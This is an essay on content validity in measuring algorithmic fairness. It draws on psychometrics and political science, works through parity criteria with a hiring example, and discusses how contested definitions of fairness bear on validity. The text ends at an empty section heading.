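# Content validity and algorithmic fairness: what a definition of a fair system must include and how its parts fit together

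## Constructs, measures and the common tests of fairness

Content validity is the degree to which a measure captures the whole of the idea it stands for and nothing else. The term comes from psychological and educational testing. An arithmetic test has less content validity if it leaves out division, or if its questions are so wordy that it partly tests reading. Algorithmic fairness is a younger field, spread over computer science, law and philosophy, that studies whether software scores, ranks or selects people fairly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) connected the two in *Measurement and Fairness*. They start from the premise that nobody can observe fairness directly. People infer it from things they can count, such as how often a system wrongly rejects members of one group, and this inference can go wrong in the same ways as a school test. The measure may include the wrong components (a failure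 of substantive validity) or relate the right components in the wrong way (a failure of structural validity).

### Measuring something nobody can observe

An attribute that people must infer in this way is a *construct*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance, such as proneness to anxiety. *Construct Validation in Organizational Behavior Research* (Edwards, 2003) took a more realist view, in which researchers invent the term but the phenomenon it describes exists anyway. For example, people were satisfied or dissatisfied with their jobs before anyone wrote a questionnaire about it. The constructs that matter for algorithmic fairness include a teacher's effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending, because school districts and courts already act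 on software scores for these attributes.

An *operationalization* is the procedure or formula used to measure a construct. It is based on a *measurement model*, a statement (usually mathematical) of how the construct relates to observable data.

Socioeconomic status makes a good small case, and Jacobs and Wallach use it themselves. A person's socioeconomic status is their social and economic position relative to other people. No instrument reads it off, so a researcher in a hurry might take income as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. Write *s* for status and *i* for income. The simplest measurement model is then

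$$s = i.$$

The researcher also has to assume how recorded income, $\hat{i}$, relates to true income. If the records are always accurate, then $\hat{i} = i$, and combining this with $s = i$ gives $s = \hat{i}$, which treats a person's recorded income as identical to their social position. Writing the assumptions down is useful because few people would defend this result if they saw it stated. The researcher could also have chosen a different relationship between income and social position. Income could grow with the square of social position, say $i = 4s^2$, or vary randomly around it.

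Either assumption can fail without the other, and the two failures need different repairs. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a rolling one-month window. Someone with a monthly wage of £1,000, paid on March 30 and again on April 29, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. A better rule about dates would fix this error in measuring income.

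An artist may have a large fortune and a small income. Even if the tax office knows the artist's income exactly, $s = i$ will put the artist near the bottom of society, because the model leaves out wealth. (Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Individual and Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status and the Association between Air Pollution and Cardiovascular Disease* warns that income and wealth are not surrogates for one another, since wealth can cushion a temporary loss of income.) A fuller model would include wealth, education, occupation and perhaps cultural capital, which is itself a construct and needs its own measurement model.

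### From a vague idea to a number

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who had measures of democracy largely in mind, proposed in 2001 that researchers keep four levels apart. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term. The *systematized concept* is the one explicit definition that a researcher picks from that range. *Indicators* are the variables that count as evidence of the concept, or as parts of it. *Scores* are the values that particular cases receive. Filled in for socioeconomic status and for fair hiring, the levels might look like this:

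| Level | Socioeconomic status | Fair hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | class, prestige, money, schooling, connections | equal treatment, reward for merit, equal chances, redress for past exclusion |
| Systematized concept | a household's command over economic resources | qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group |
| Indicators | annual income, net wealth | share of qualified applicants selected, by group |
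| Scores | $31,000 and $4,000 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

Researchers mostly work down the table, but also go back up. If a score classifies a rich artist as poor, they have reason to re-examine the indicators, and possibly the definition.

Adcock and Collier use "indicator" for both the variable (net wealth) and the procedure for scoring it (a survey question, a tax record). *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which adapts their scheme to the evaluation of AI systems, uses "indicator" only for the variable and calls the procedure a "measurement instrument". The second usage is more convenient because it distinguishes choosing a variable badly from recording a well-chosen one sloppily.

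The four levels are useful mainly because they separate disputes about definition from disputes about measurement. If one researcher wants cultural capital included in socioeconomic status and another doesn't, they disagree about the definition, and better data will not settle it. If they agree on net wealth but one trusts tax records and the other trusts surveys, data may well settle it. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers studying fairness have likewise put their effort into operationalization and neglected the definition that should come before it. In practice, researchers tend to say that a system should be fair and then present a formula, which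 commits them to a definition of fairness, possibly without their noticing.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is taken to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought it mattered whenever no single criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured. Edwards adds that it is not a property of the measure itself, since the same income figure may be decent evidence of whether someone can pay the rent but poor evidence of their social position. This view is still current in testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, treats validity as a property of the interpretation and use of scores. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, one of which is content validity. The other six are face validity (whether the scores look plausible),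 convergent validity (whether they agree with other validated measures of the same construct), discriminant validity (whether they track a different construct more closely than they should), predictive validity (whether they predict related things that the measure leaves out), hypothesis validity (whether they support substantive hypotheses about the construct), and consequential validity (how using the scores affects people).

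A measure can do fairly well on several other kinds of validity and still have poor content validity. Income ranks a chief executive above a barista, so it looks plausible as a measure of socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach expect it would also predict a fair amount about people at both ends of the scale. But it leaves out wealth, and checking plausibility or prediction might not reveal that.

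### Four parity criteria

Most technical work on algorithmic fairness measures fairness with a *parity criterion*, a requirement that some rate be equal across groups. Four of these rates come up often.

Suppose a system selects applicants for a job. For each applicant, let *G* be the group they belong to (A or B), let *Y* be 1 if they are qualified and 0 if they are not, and let $\hat{Y}$ be 1 if the system selects them and 0 if it rejects them. The expression $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A)$ is the probability that the system selects a member of group A. In a finite pool, this is the share of group A that the system selects.

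**Equal selection rates.** The system selects the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

This criterion is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Its formula does not include *Y*, so whether a system meets it does not depend on who is qualified.

**Equal true positive rates.** Among qualified applicants, the system selects the same share of each group:

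$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named this "equal opportunity" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They thought that people who would repay a loan, for instance, should have an equal chance of getting one.

**Equal false positive rates.** Among unqualified applicants, the system selects the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

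A system that has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates satisfies what Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds.

**Equal precision.** Among the applicants that the system selects, the same share is qualified in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Equal precision across groups is usually called predictive parity. Its formula resembles the one for true positive rates with *Y* and $\hat{Y}$ swapped. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who are accepted, while precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified.

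Researchers still rely on these definitions, which are several years old. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity as its three standard notions of fairness, reports the gap between groups on each, and treats a smaller gap as fairer.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, found the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent". Even the word "positive" can refer to a good or a bad outcome. In hiring, a positive is good for the applicant, but in predicting crime or loan default, researchers usually call the bad outcome positive, so a false positive harms the person being assessed. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion.

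### A system that passes two tests and fails two

Let each group contain 100 applicants. In group A, 50 are qualified; the system selects 50 people, 40 of them qualified. In group B, 30 are qualified; the system selects 30 people, 24 of them qualified. Everything else follows by subtraction:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 6 |
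| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 6 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 64 |

The four rates come out as follows:

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/100 = 0.30 | no |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 | yes |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 6/70 ≈ 0.086 | no |
| Precision | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 | yes |

So the system satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, but it violates demographic parity and, because the false positive rates differ, equalized odds. Both violations are large. Group B's selection rate is 60 percent of group A's, well below the 80 percent threshold cited in American discussions of disparate impact law, and group A's false positive rate is more than twice group B's.

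A defender of the system can point out that a perfect system, one that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else, would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. It would fail the test of equal selection rates by the same margin as the imperfect system and pass the other three tests. Hardt and colleagues make this objection to demographic parity in general, because the criterion rules out the perfectly accurate predictor wherever the groups differ in *Y*.

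They also object that a careless employer can easily satisfy the criterion. Suppose the employer keeps the system for group A but hires 50 people from group B at random. Selection rates are now equal at 0.50, but only about 15 of the 50 people hired from group B will be qualified, compared with 40 of the 50 from group A. *Classification* adds that the new hires from group B will do worse on average, giving the group a bad track record that the employer created.

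That defense depends heavily on the word "qualified". The example stipulates who is qualified, but a real employer has only a record that stands in for qualification, such as past performance reviews, and that record may reflect past injustices. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can meet a criterion of group fairness and still predict the wrong quantity. A critic who distrusts the record has a reason to return to comparing selection rates, the only one of the four tests that doesn't use it.

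The false positive rates are harder to interpret. An unqualified member of group A has a one in five chance of getting a job, and an unqualified member of group B has about one in twelve. If anyone has a grievance, it is the unqualified members of group B, who are less likely to get a job they aren't qualified for, and some people will doubt that this is unfair at all. But the same counts could describe a court, where "selected" means that a judge detains a defendant as high-risk and "qualified" means that the defendant would in fact reoffend. The judge then detains 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, and 6 of the 70 in group B. The gap is the same size, but now group A has the grievance, and it is serious.

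COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score had predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that both sides' figures were correct. She also proved that an imperfect score with predictive parity cannot equalize both error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

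Small changes of definition can flip a verdict too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by everyone predicted to have it. The standard definition divides by everyone who lacks the trait. On the encyclopedia's wording the hiring system scores 10/50 in group A and 6/30 in group B, which is 0.20 both times, and a failed test turns into a passed one. (The encyclopedia's quantity is just one minus precision, so this version of the test can never disagree with predictive parity.)

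All four tests need only the eight counts in the first of the two tables. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they depend only on group, outcome and prediction, and not on which features the system used or how it used them. Suppose one employer reads each applicant's work and hears appeals from those it turns down, while another feeds postcodes into a formula and refuses to discuss the result. The two could produce identical counts, and they would then get the same results on every parity criterion. Whether they are equally fair depends on what fairness includes, and Chouldechova, who helped work out the statistics, describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

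The hiring system passes two tests and fails two, but these results alone don't determine whether it is fair. Someone who demands all four parities will call it unfair, while someone who cares only about the chances of qualified applicants will call it fair. Someone who averages the gaps will get a number and then have to decide how large is too large. All three must choose which of these tests, if any, belong to fairness and how to combine them, and the table doesn't settle that choice.

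## What content validity asks and where its two parts came from

Anyone choosing which tests belong to fairness, and how to combine them, needs a way to tell a good choice from a bad one. Political scientists faced the same problem earlier with democracy, which had many rival indexes. Adcock and Collier use a scheme whose levels run from the background concept down to scores, and they treat content validity as a comparison between two of those levels, the indicator and the systematized concept (the definition). They ask whether the indicator omits key elements of the definition and whether it includes elements that don't belong there.

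### Two faulty measures of democracy

In 2000 the sociologist Pamela Paxton compared several prominent scholars' definitions of democracy with the indicators they used to measure it. Kenneth Bollen, Samuel Huntington, Seymour Martin Lipset and others in effect included universal suffrage in their definitions, but their indicators considered only whether men could vote. Switzerland could therefore count as a democracy decades before Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1971. Paxton took each definition as given and pointed out that the indicator left part of it out, so even a scholar who disagreed with her about democracy could accept the criticism. She then built an indicator that included women's suffrage, and her findings changed substantially.

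According to Bollen and Michael Coppedge, Tatu Vanhanen's index of democracy has the opposite fault, because it also measures the structure of the party system, which is a different concept. To capture political competition, Vanhanen used the percentage of votes won by parties other than the largest. Suppose two countries hold equally free elections. In the first, two parties split the vote 52 to 48, so it scores 48. In the second, five parties win 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, so it scores 70. Nothing in the example makes the second country more democratic, and the first had a slightly closer race. The 22 extra points come from the number and size of the parties.

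Both criticisms depend on a fixed definition. By the late twentieth century scholars considered universal suffrage essential to democracy, but people in the nineteenth century did not. Some researchers who compare the two periods judge each regime by the norms of its own time, so for them an indicator that covers only men's suffrage omits nothing when they apply it to a nineteenth-century country. Adcock and Collier make the same point about Mexico, whose dominant party handed over power in 2000. They argue that nobody can say whether the country deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before then until the person asking explains which definition of democracy the score is supposed to reflect.

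Sometimes the comparison exposes a gap in the definition instead. Scholars who defined democracy by its procedures, such as free elections, noticed that some elected governments in Central and South America would score high even though the military kept whole areas of policy to itself. The indicators matched the definition well enough, so many of these scholars changed the definition, adding a requirement that the elected government have real power to govern. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it helps the definition express what its users already had in mind.

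Individual cases often reveal such faults. Guillermo O'Donnell considered a proposal to count a democracy as consolidated if it could withstand severe crises. By that standard, some Latin American democracies were more consolidated than those of southern Europe. O'Donnell found this ranking absurd and rejected the standard.

Adcock and Collier don't expect any indicator to capture a definition completely. A fuller indicator costs more and is harder to use, and at some point further additions do more harm than good. They suggest checking whether a proposed addition changes the scores. Paxton's addition changed them, so it was worth including.

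### Underrepresentation and irrelevant variance

Educational testers have their own names for the two faults, which Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, explained in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary because of something outside it. Messick thought every assessment had some of both.

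Underrepresentation is the same fault as omission. Irrelevant variance is a wider category than the inclusion of a wrong element, because Messick also counts effects of the method, such as a person's tendency to guess. Guessing affects scores even though nobody puts it into a test as a component. Similarly, the designers of the British benefits rule that could double a claimant's apparent income included only wages, but the scores still varied with the dates on which employers paid. Checking the list of components can therefore miss something irrelevant that affects the result.

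Messick distinguished irrelevant difficulty, which lowers some people's scores, from irrelevant easiness, which raises them. Wordy arithmetic questions are irrelevantly difficult for poor readers, and a reading test is irrelevantly easy for the few candidates who already know the passage. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds the recent case of candidates who copy an AI's answer on a test of how well they use AI.

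These errors matter for fairness because they rarely affect everyone equally. Messick considered irrelevant difficulty a major source of bias in scores and of unfairness in how institutions use them. For example, *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* cites a 2019 finding that toxicity detectors, which are meant to identify abusive language, failed to account for dialect and cultural context and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. But a gap between groups does not prove that a measure is faulty. Messick distinguished gaps caused by underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, which the makers of the measure should investigate, from gaps that a valid measure reports correctly, which he regarded as a problem for social policy.

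Whether a skill is irrelevant again depends on the definition. Skill at explaining mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes both knowledge and explanation. An essay question could therefore contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but be an essential part of a test of mathematical power.

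Leaving something out also changes the influence of what remains. *Content validity*, a chapter of an open textbook on testing, describes a hypothetical test for panic attacks that has no question about nausea, so the question about fear of dying may have too much influence. If four symptoms are weighted equally, each supplies a quarter of the score. Dropping one raises each remaining symptom's share to a third, although nobody decided that those symptoms matter more.

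Some recent work on evaluating AI keeps only the part of content validity that concerns omissions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of a construct or only an easily measurable subset. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models to grade text, summarizes Jacobs and Wallach's version as capturing "all relevant aspects" of the construct. Under either wording, a measure of socioeconomic status that combined income, wealth, education, occupation and height would pass because it leaves out nothing important, even though height is not part of socioeconomic status.

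### How "substantive" changed its meaning

The two questions about democracy concern which elements a measure contains, but a measure can also go wrong in how it combines them. For example, an index might give a country one point if every adult can vote and one point if more than one party can win, then add the points. A one-party state where every adult can vote would get one point out of two. Someone who thinks a democracy must have both features will object to adding the points, even though both elements belong in the index.

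Psychologists were considering both problems by the 1950s, though not under one heading. Early testers had largely judged a test by how well it predicted some outcome. When Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955, content validity was one of four officially recognized types of validity. Testers established it by defining a universe of possible questions and sampling from it systematically. Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983), gives the example of a spelling test for third graders. If the words represent those that third graders have been learning, there is some reason to take the scores as a measure of their spelling. This approach requires people to accept that the universe defines what they want to measure, which is much harder for anxiety or fairness than for a word list.

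Two years later, the psychologist Jane Loevinger (1957) described a substantive and a structural component of construct validity. She discussed content validity within the substantive component, as one way of using content to select questions. She also discussed empirical keying there, in which the test maker keeps the questions that separate two groups, whatever they are about. The MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, was built this way, using differences between the answers of psychiatric patients and those of other people.

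The structural component concerned how the parts relate to one another. The interpersonal circumplex, a model of personality, arranges traits around a circle, with similar traits side by side and opposites, such as dominance and submissiveness, across from each other. Scores on a test based on this model should follow the same pattern. A test with excellent questions about each trait could still fail this requirement if, for instance, people who scored high on dominance also tended to score high on submissiveness. In *Constructing Personality Tests to Meet a Structural Criterion*, Gurtman (1993) used the circumplex to show how test makers could build structure in from the start, and complained that they had generally emphasized substance "to the neglect of structure".

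By 1995 the types of validity had merged into a single concept, which Messick divided into six aspects. Three of them are content, substantive and structural, and the other three concern whether scores generalize, how they relate to other measures and what happens when people use them. The content aspect covers the tasks' relevance, representativeness and technical quality. The structural aspect, which Messick credits to Loevinger, requires the scoring to combine the parts as the construct does. The substantive aspect concerns evidence about how people think while taking the test. On a test of arithmetic reasoning, for example, a pupil may reason through a problem or just recognize it from last week's homework. An expert reading the question can't tell which will happen, so researchers ask pupils to think aloud, track their eye movements or time their answers.

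Jacobs and Wallach, who cite both Loevinger and Messick, combined these ideas in a new way by placing substantive and structural validity under content validity, along with contestedness. Contestedness concerns whether people share one understanding of the construct. They also use "substantive" differently, to mean that a measure includes all the components that belong to the construct and no others.

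| | Content | Substantive | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loevinger, 1957 | a topic within the substantive component | how test makers select questions | how the parts of a test relate to one another |
| Messick, 1995 | whether tasks are relevant, representative and well made | whether people taking the test use the mental processes that theory predicts | whether the scoring combines the parts as the construct does |
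| Jacobs and Wallach, 2021 | the heading for contestedness, substantive and structural validity | whether the measure includes those and only those components that belong | whether the measure relates the components to the construct, and to one another, as theory does |

The structural column changes little. In the other two columns, most of what Messick called content is now called "substantive", and his evidence about mental processes is no longer included. So someone who reports that an arithmetic test has good substantive validity might have recorded pupils thinking aloud or might have argued that division belongs in arithmetic, and neither can replace the other.

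The change makes fairly good sense when the measure is a parity criterion, because a formula for comparing selection rates has no test taker whose thoughts anyone could record. But the older sense is still useful for some of the systems that such formulas assess. COMPAS draws partly on a questionnaire, and a researcher might well want to know how defendants interpret its questions and whether they answer honestly.

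### Two parts or three

Counting contestedness, Jacobs and Wallach's content validity has three parts. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for assessing fairness, repeats them as questions for practitioners: whether there is a single understanding of the construct, whether the measure contains the properties related to the construct and only those, and whether it captures the relationships between those properties.

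Accounts that divide content validity into two parts usually mean substance and structure. These are the two ways a measure can fail to match a definition, and a better measure can fix either one. Contestedness comes from people disagreeing about the construct itself, so changing a formula will not remove it. Adcock and Collier exclude disputes over the background concept from validity, while Jacobs and Wallach include them.

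In an early draft of *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach also divided content validity into two parts, but defined them as two kinds of agreement. People must agree on some coherent understanding of the construct, and the measure must agree with that understanding. The draft treated structure as a further question about the second kind of agreement. Its example was socioeconomic status. A doctor working for Médecins Sans Frontières may have high occupational status and a low income, while two janitors, one in Palo Alto and one in Nebraska, may have the same occupational status and very different incomes. A measure based on income alone fails on substance because it leaves out occupation and place. Adding them would still leave open how much each component should count, and whether income should count for less in an expensive city. The published version made such questions a separate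 part, which seems to be an improvement because a complete list of components doesn't answer them.

### The definition and the instrument

In 2025, Wallach returned to the subject with a larger group, applying substantive and structural validity once to the definition and once to the measurement instrument. They call arguments about the definition "conceptual debates" and those about the instrument "operational debates."

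Their main example is a measure of how much demeaning text about certain social groups an AI system produces. The definition lists linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease, and states that the measurement is the total number of occurrences. The instrument consists of human annotators, their written guidelines and the software that adds up their counts. Each of the four combinations can fail independently:

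| | Definition | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive validity | the list of patterns leaves out slurs | annotators count harmless mentions of animals as comparisons |
| Structural validity | the definition adds the counts, although one slur may demean people more than several milder remarks | a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total |

The missing slurs and the bug come from Wallach and colleagues, and the other two entries are hypothetical. Suppose a piece of text contains two comparisons to animals, three to objects and one to a disease. Under the definition, the total is 6. If the bug drops the comparisons to objects, the software outputs 3, even though the definition is no worse and the annotators made no mistakes.

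Separating the two levels helps mainly in deciding whom to consult. People with disabilities may point out that the list should include calling a disabled person "inspirational", which programmers might never think of, but people consulted for that knowledge are unlikely to find a bug in the code that adds up the counts. Wallach and colleagues expect outsiders to find the definition much easier to discuss than the instrument, and they recommend asking people from the affected groups about the definition before anyone uses the measurements.

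Adcock and Collier take the definition as given and compare the indicator with it, but Wallach and colleagues treat choosing the indicators as the last step of writing the definition, so the instrument includes only the scoring procedures. Under their scheme, the scholars whom Paxton criticized made a conceptual mistake, because they chose the wrong variable. If they had chosen the share of all adults entitled to vote but looked up only the records for men, the mistake would have been operational. The scores could have been the same in both cases, so a critic would have to read the definition to know which mistake they had made.

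### Whether content validity is validity at all

Some psychologists have argued that content validity is not a kind of validity. Fitzpatrick traces this view to Goldine Gleser in 1969, Messick in 1975 and Mary Tenopyr in 1977, and also cites Robert Guion's 1977 article "Content Validity: The Source of My Discontent". In her account of their reasoning, validity is the soundness of an interpretation of scores, so evidence of validity has to come from studying scores. An expert who reviews a test's content studies the questions, and could finish before anyone had taken the test, so the review can't establish validity.

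For example, every question on a mathematics test may be correct and belong to the course, and a panel of teachers may approve them all. But if the time limit is too short, the scores will partly reflect speed, and approving the questions does not rule this out.

Fitzpatrick also found that specialists used the term "content validity" in six ways. It could refer to how adequately the questions or the answers sampled a subject, how relevant the questions or the answers were, how clearly the tester had defined the subject, or the technical quality of the questions. She proposed moving everything about answers to construct validity and giving the useful judgments about questions new names, such as "content representativeness" and "content relevance". This would leave no use for the term "content validity", so she recommended dropping it.

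She still thought content should be checked, and held that a measuring procedure that doesn't fit its own definition is scientifically inadmissible. Her complaint is that the word "validity" implies more than the check can establish, and some textbooks of the time did tell test developers that content validity was enough. Linn, in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980), also observed that content validity concerns questions and not answers, but he kept the term and described what it names as important though not sufficient. Messick ended up fairly close to Linn's position. He included content as one aspect of validity in his 1995 scheme, but insisted that expert judgment of content is not enough by itself.

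Adcock and Collier, citing a 1998 review by the psychometrician Stephen Sireci, likewise call valid content necessary but not sufficient. An indicator with the right content can still produce bad scores if the people who code the cases make mistakes. They also draw on Sireci to note that content validation arose as a corrective to methods that analyzed only scores. Statistics on scores can miss an omission, because indexes of democracy that all ignore women's suffrage may still agree closely with one another. Paxton addressed this problem by arguing from the definition first and then using scores to show how much the omission mattered.

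Richard Zeller and Edward Carmines had a different worry, that content is exceedingly difficult to check for the abstract concepts of social science. Fairness is one such concept. Adcock and Collier accept the difficulty but think that much of it disappears once researchers settle on a systematized concept, because they can then compare the measure with a definition instead of with everything people have meant by the word.

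The objection is somewhat weaker for a parity criterion than for a school test. A pupil may misread a test question, guess or run out of time, and any of these can affect the score. A parity criterion turns a set of counts into a result by arithmetic, so a reader can learn a good deal about what the result means from the formula. But the counts themselves can be wrong. In the hiring example, the system selected 80 percent of the qualified applicants in each group. Suppose the employer's records mark 30 people in group B as qualified when 40 are, and the system rejected all ten whom the records missed. The system then selected only 24 of 40, or 60 percent. The formula for true positive rates has exactly the right content for someone who defines fair hiring as an equal chance for qualified people, but with these records it would still give 80 percent for both groups.

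## Deciding which understanding of fairness is being measured

A measure of fairness, like a measure of democracy, is complete or incomplete only relative to a definition. Someone who defines fair hiring as an equal chance for qualified people has no use for selection rates, but selection rates may be the most important component for someone who thinks fair hiring should make up for past exclusion. So nobody can tell whether a list of components is complete or contains anything irrelevant before choosing an understanding of fairness. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) counts dozens of interpretations of the English word, among them equity, consistency, impartiality and honesty, and adds that translators find the word notoriously difficult.

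### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, called a concept essentially contested if using it properly "inevitably involves endless disputes" about its proper use. He started from two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it was painted in oils or tempera still agree on what "painted in oils" means, and examining the paint could settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about it and differ only over how to use the term "work of art" properly.

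He illustrated this with an imaginary sport, a kind of bowling with no points and no judges. The champion is whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call their team the true champion. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so everyone gives every factor some weight. But they rank the factors differently, and they have no general principle for deciding whose ranking is right.

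Gallie listed five conditions that define an essentially contested concept. The concept expresses approval of an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and what counts as achieving it may change unpredictably. Each side also knows that others use the concept differently and defends its own use against theirs.

A dispute can look much the same from outside when two groups are unknowingly using one word for two things. To rule this out, Gallie added two more conditions. All sides must trace their use of the word to an example whose authority they all accept, as rival democrats do with the French Revolution and similar revolts against inequality. It must also be plausible that the competition between them keeps the original achievement alive or improves it.

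Gallie's own examples of essentially contested concepts are art, democracy, religious traditions and social justice. Fairness is not among them, and social justice comes closest. Gallie thought people understood social justice in just two ways, as giving individuals what they have earned or as sharing out what people produce together so that everyone who cooperates can live decently. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) called fairness essentially contested in *This Thing Called Fairness*, and Jacobs and Wallach later did the same.

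Fairness plainly meets most of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, but the one about a shared example is doubtful. Mulligan and colleagues report that different disciplines sometimes use "fairness" for related but different ideas. A lawyer thinking about hearings and a computer scientist thinking about error rates may not be disagreeing, and could end their argument by using a different word for each idea. But Jacobs and Wallach don't need Gallie's full theory, because their argument requires only that fairness has several understandings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. That is hard to deny. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites a 2018 survey that found 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no predictions alone, and several studies in which ordinary people generally failed to agree on what makes an algorithm fair.

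Stating definitions will clear up confusion about what people mean by fairness. But if fairness is essentially contested, people will go on disagreeing after everyone has explained what they mean, because each side thinks its own use is the right one.

### Three places to put the disagreement

Researchers on measurement disagree about what to do with such a concept. According to Jacobs and Wallach, one tradition requires a single understanding of the construct before anyone can establish content validity. They cite the statistician David Hand and the political scientist Simon Jackman for this view. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) describes a similar rule for educational tests. Before checking the questions, the testers look for "external consensus" by asking a panel of independent experts whether the test's definition of its subject matches the field's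 prevailing notions.

Requiring an agreed definition works well where an institution has already settled the content. A school test can take its definition from the curriculum, and a licensing exam can take it from a study of what people in the job do. Readers then know roughly what a score means, and a test maker can't easily substitute an unusual idea of algebra. Fairness has no comparable source for its definition, so under a strict version of the rule, nobody could establish the content validity of any fairness measure, except by picking a panel whose members already agreed. As Jacobs (2021) writes in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, "something is still being implemented" even without an agreed definition, so refusing to assess the measure would not keep the system out of use.

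Jacobs and Wallach therefore require only that people state which understanding they are measuring. (They cite a 1998 article by Sireci for this looser rule, although Sireci's later work with Faulkner-Bond also asks for consensus.) One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programs. The aim is to find the patients who would benefit most, and "benefit" could mean several things. The designers stated their assumption that patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most. A doctor might object that extra care makes more difference early in an illness than late. Because the designers wrote their assumption down, the doctor can dispute it without examining the software.

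This position is weak because it applies two different standards. Jacobs and Wallach write that a single measure is unlikely to capture a construct that has several understandings. Read strictly, this gives every fairness measure poor content validity, since each omits something that rival understandings include. Elsewhere they compare a measure only with the understanding its makers chose, so a measure of a narrow, clearly stated idea could do very well. Their rule is useful only under this second standard, but then disagreement about what fairness means never counts against a measure and only requires its makers to explain their choice.

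Adcock and Collier avoid the ambiguity by keeping disputes about the background concept out of measurement validity. If researchers compare a measure with a concept that has five meanings, they may get five answers about whether the measure is valid. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures and deliberately left out what governments do for people. Critics have wanted to add social and economic outcomes. Adcock and Collier consider this debate important, but it does not affect whether a given index matches Schumpeter's definition, which his critics and admirers could assess together.

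Their approach also allows a narrow definition where research needs one. A researcher studying whether democracy reduces economic inequality has to leave equality out of the definition of democracy, or part of the answer will be true by definition. Likewise, someone who defines fair hiring as equal selection rates can't discover that fair hiring leads to a more mixed workforce.

The drawback is that a developer can truthfully report a valid measure of a definition of fairness that most of the people affected would reject. Adcock and Collier do want researchers to argue about definitions, but as a separate task. Scholars can do this in journals. A company may include validity on a checklist and never have the separate argument about definitions.

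Adcock and Collier agree with Jacobs and Wallach that the first step in measuring a concept such as fairness is to write down its definition, but the two pairs differ over what the word "valid" covers. Adcock and Collier's usage is cleaner and probably serves research better, because readers can look up the definition and dispute it. The case for Jacobs and Wallach's usage is stronger in an audit, because it requires the auditor to report on the definition as well, and most people may see only the verdict.

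### Individual and group fairness

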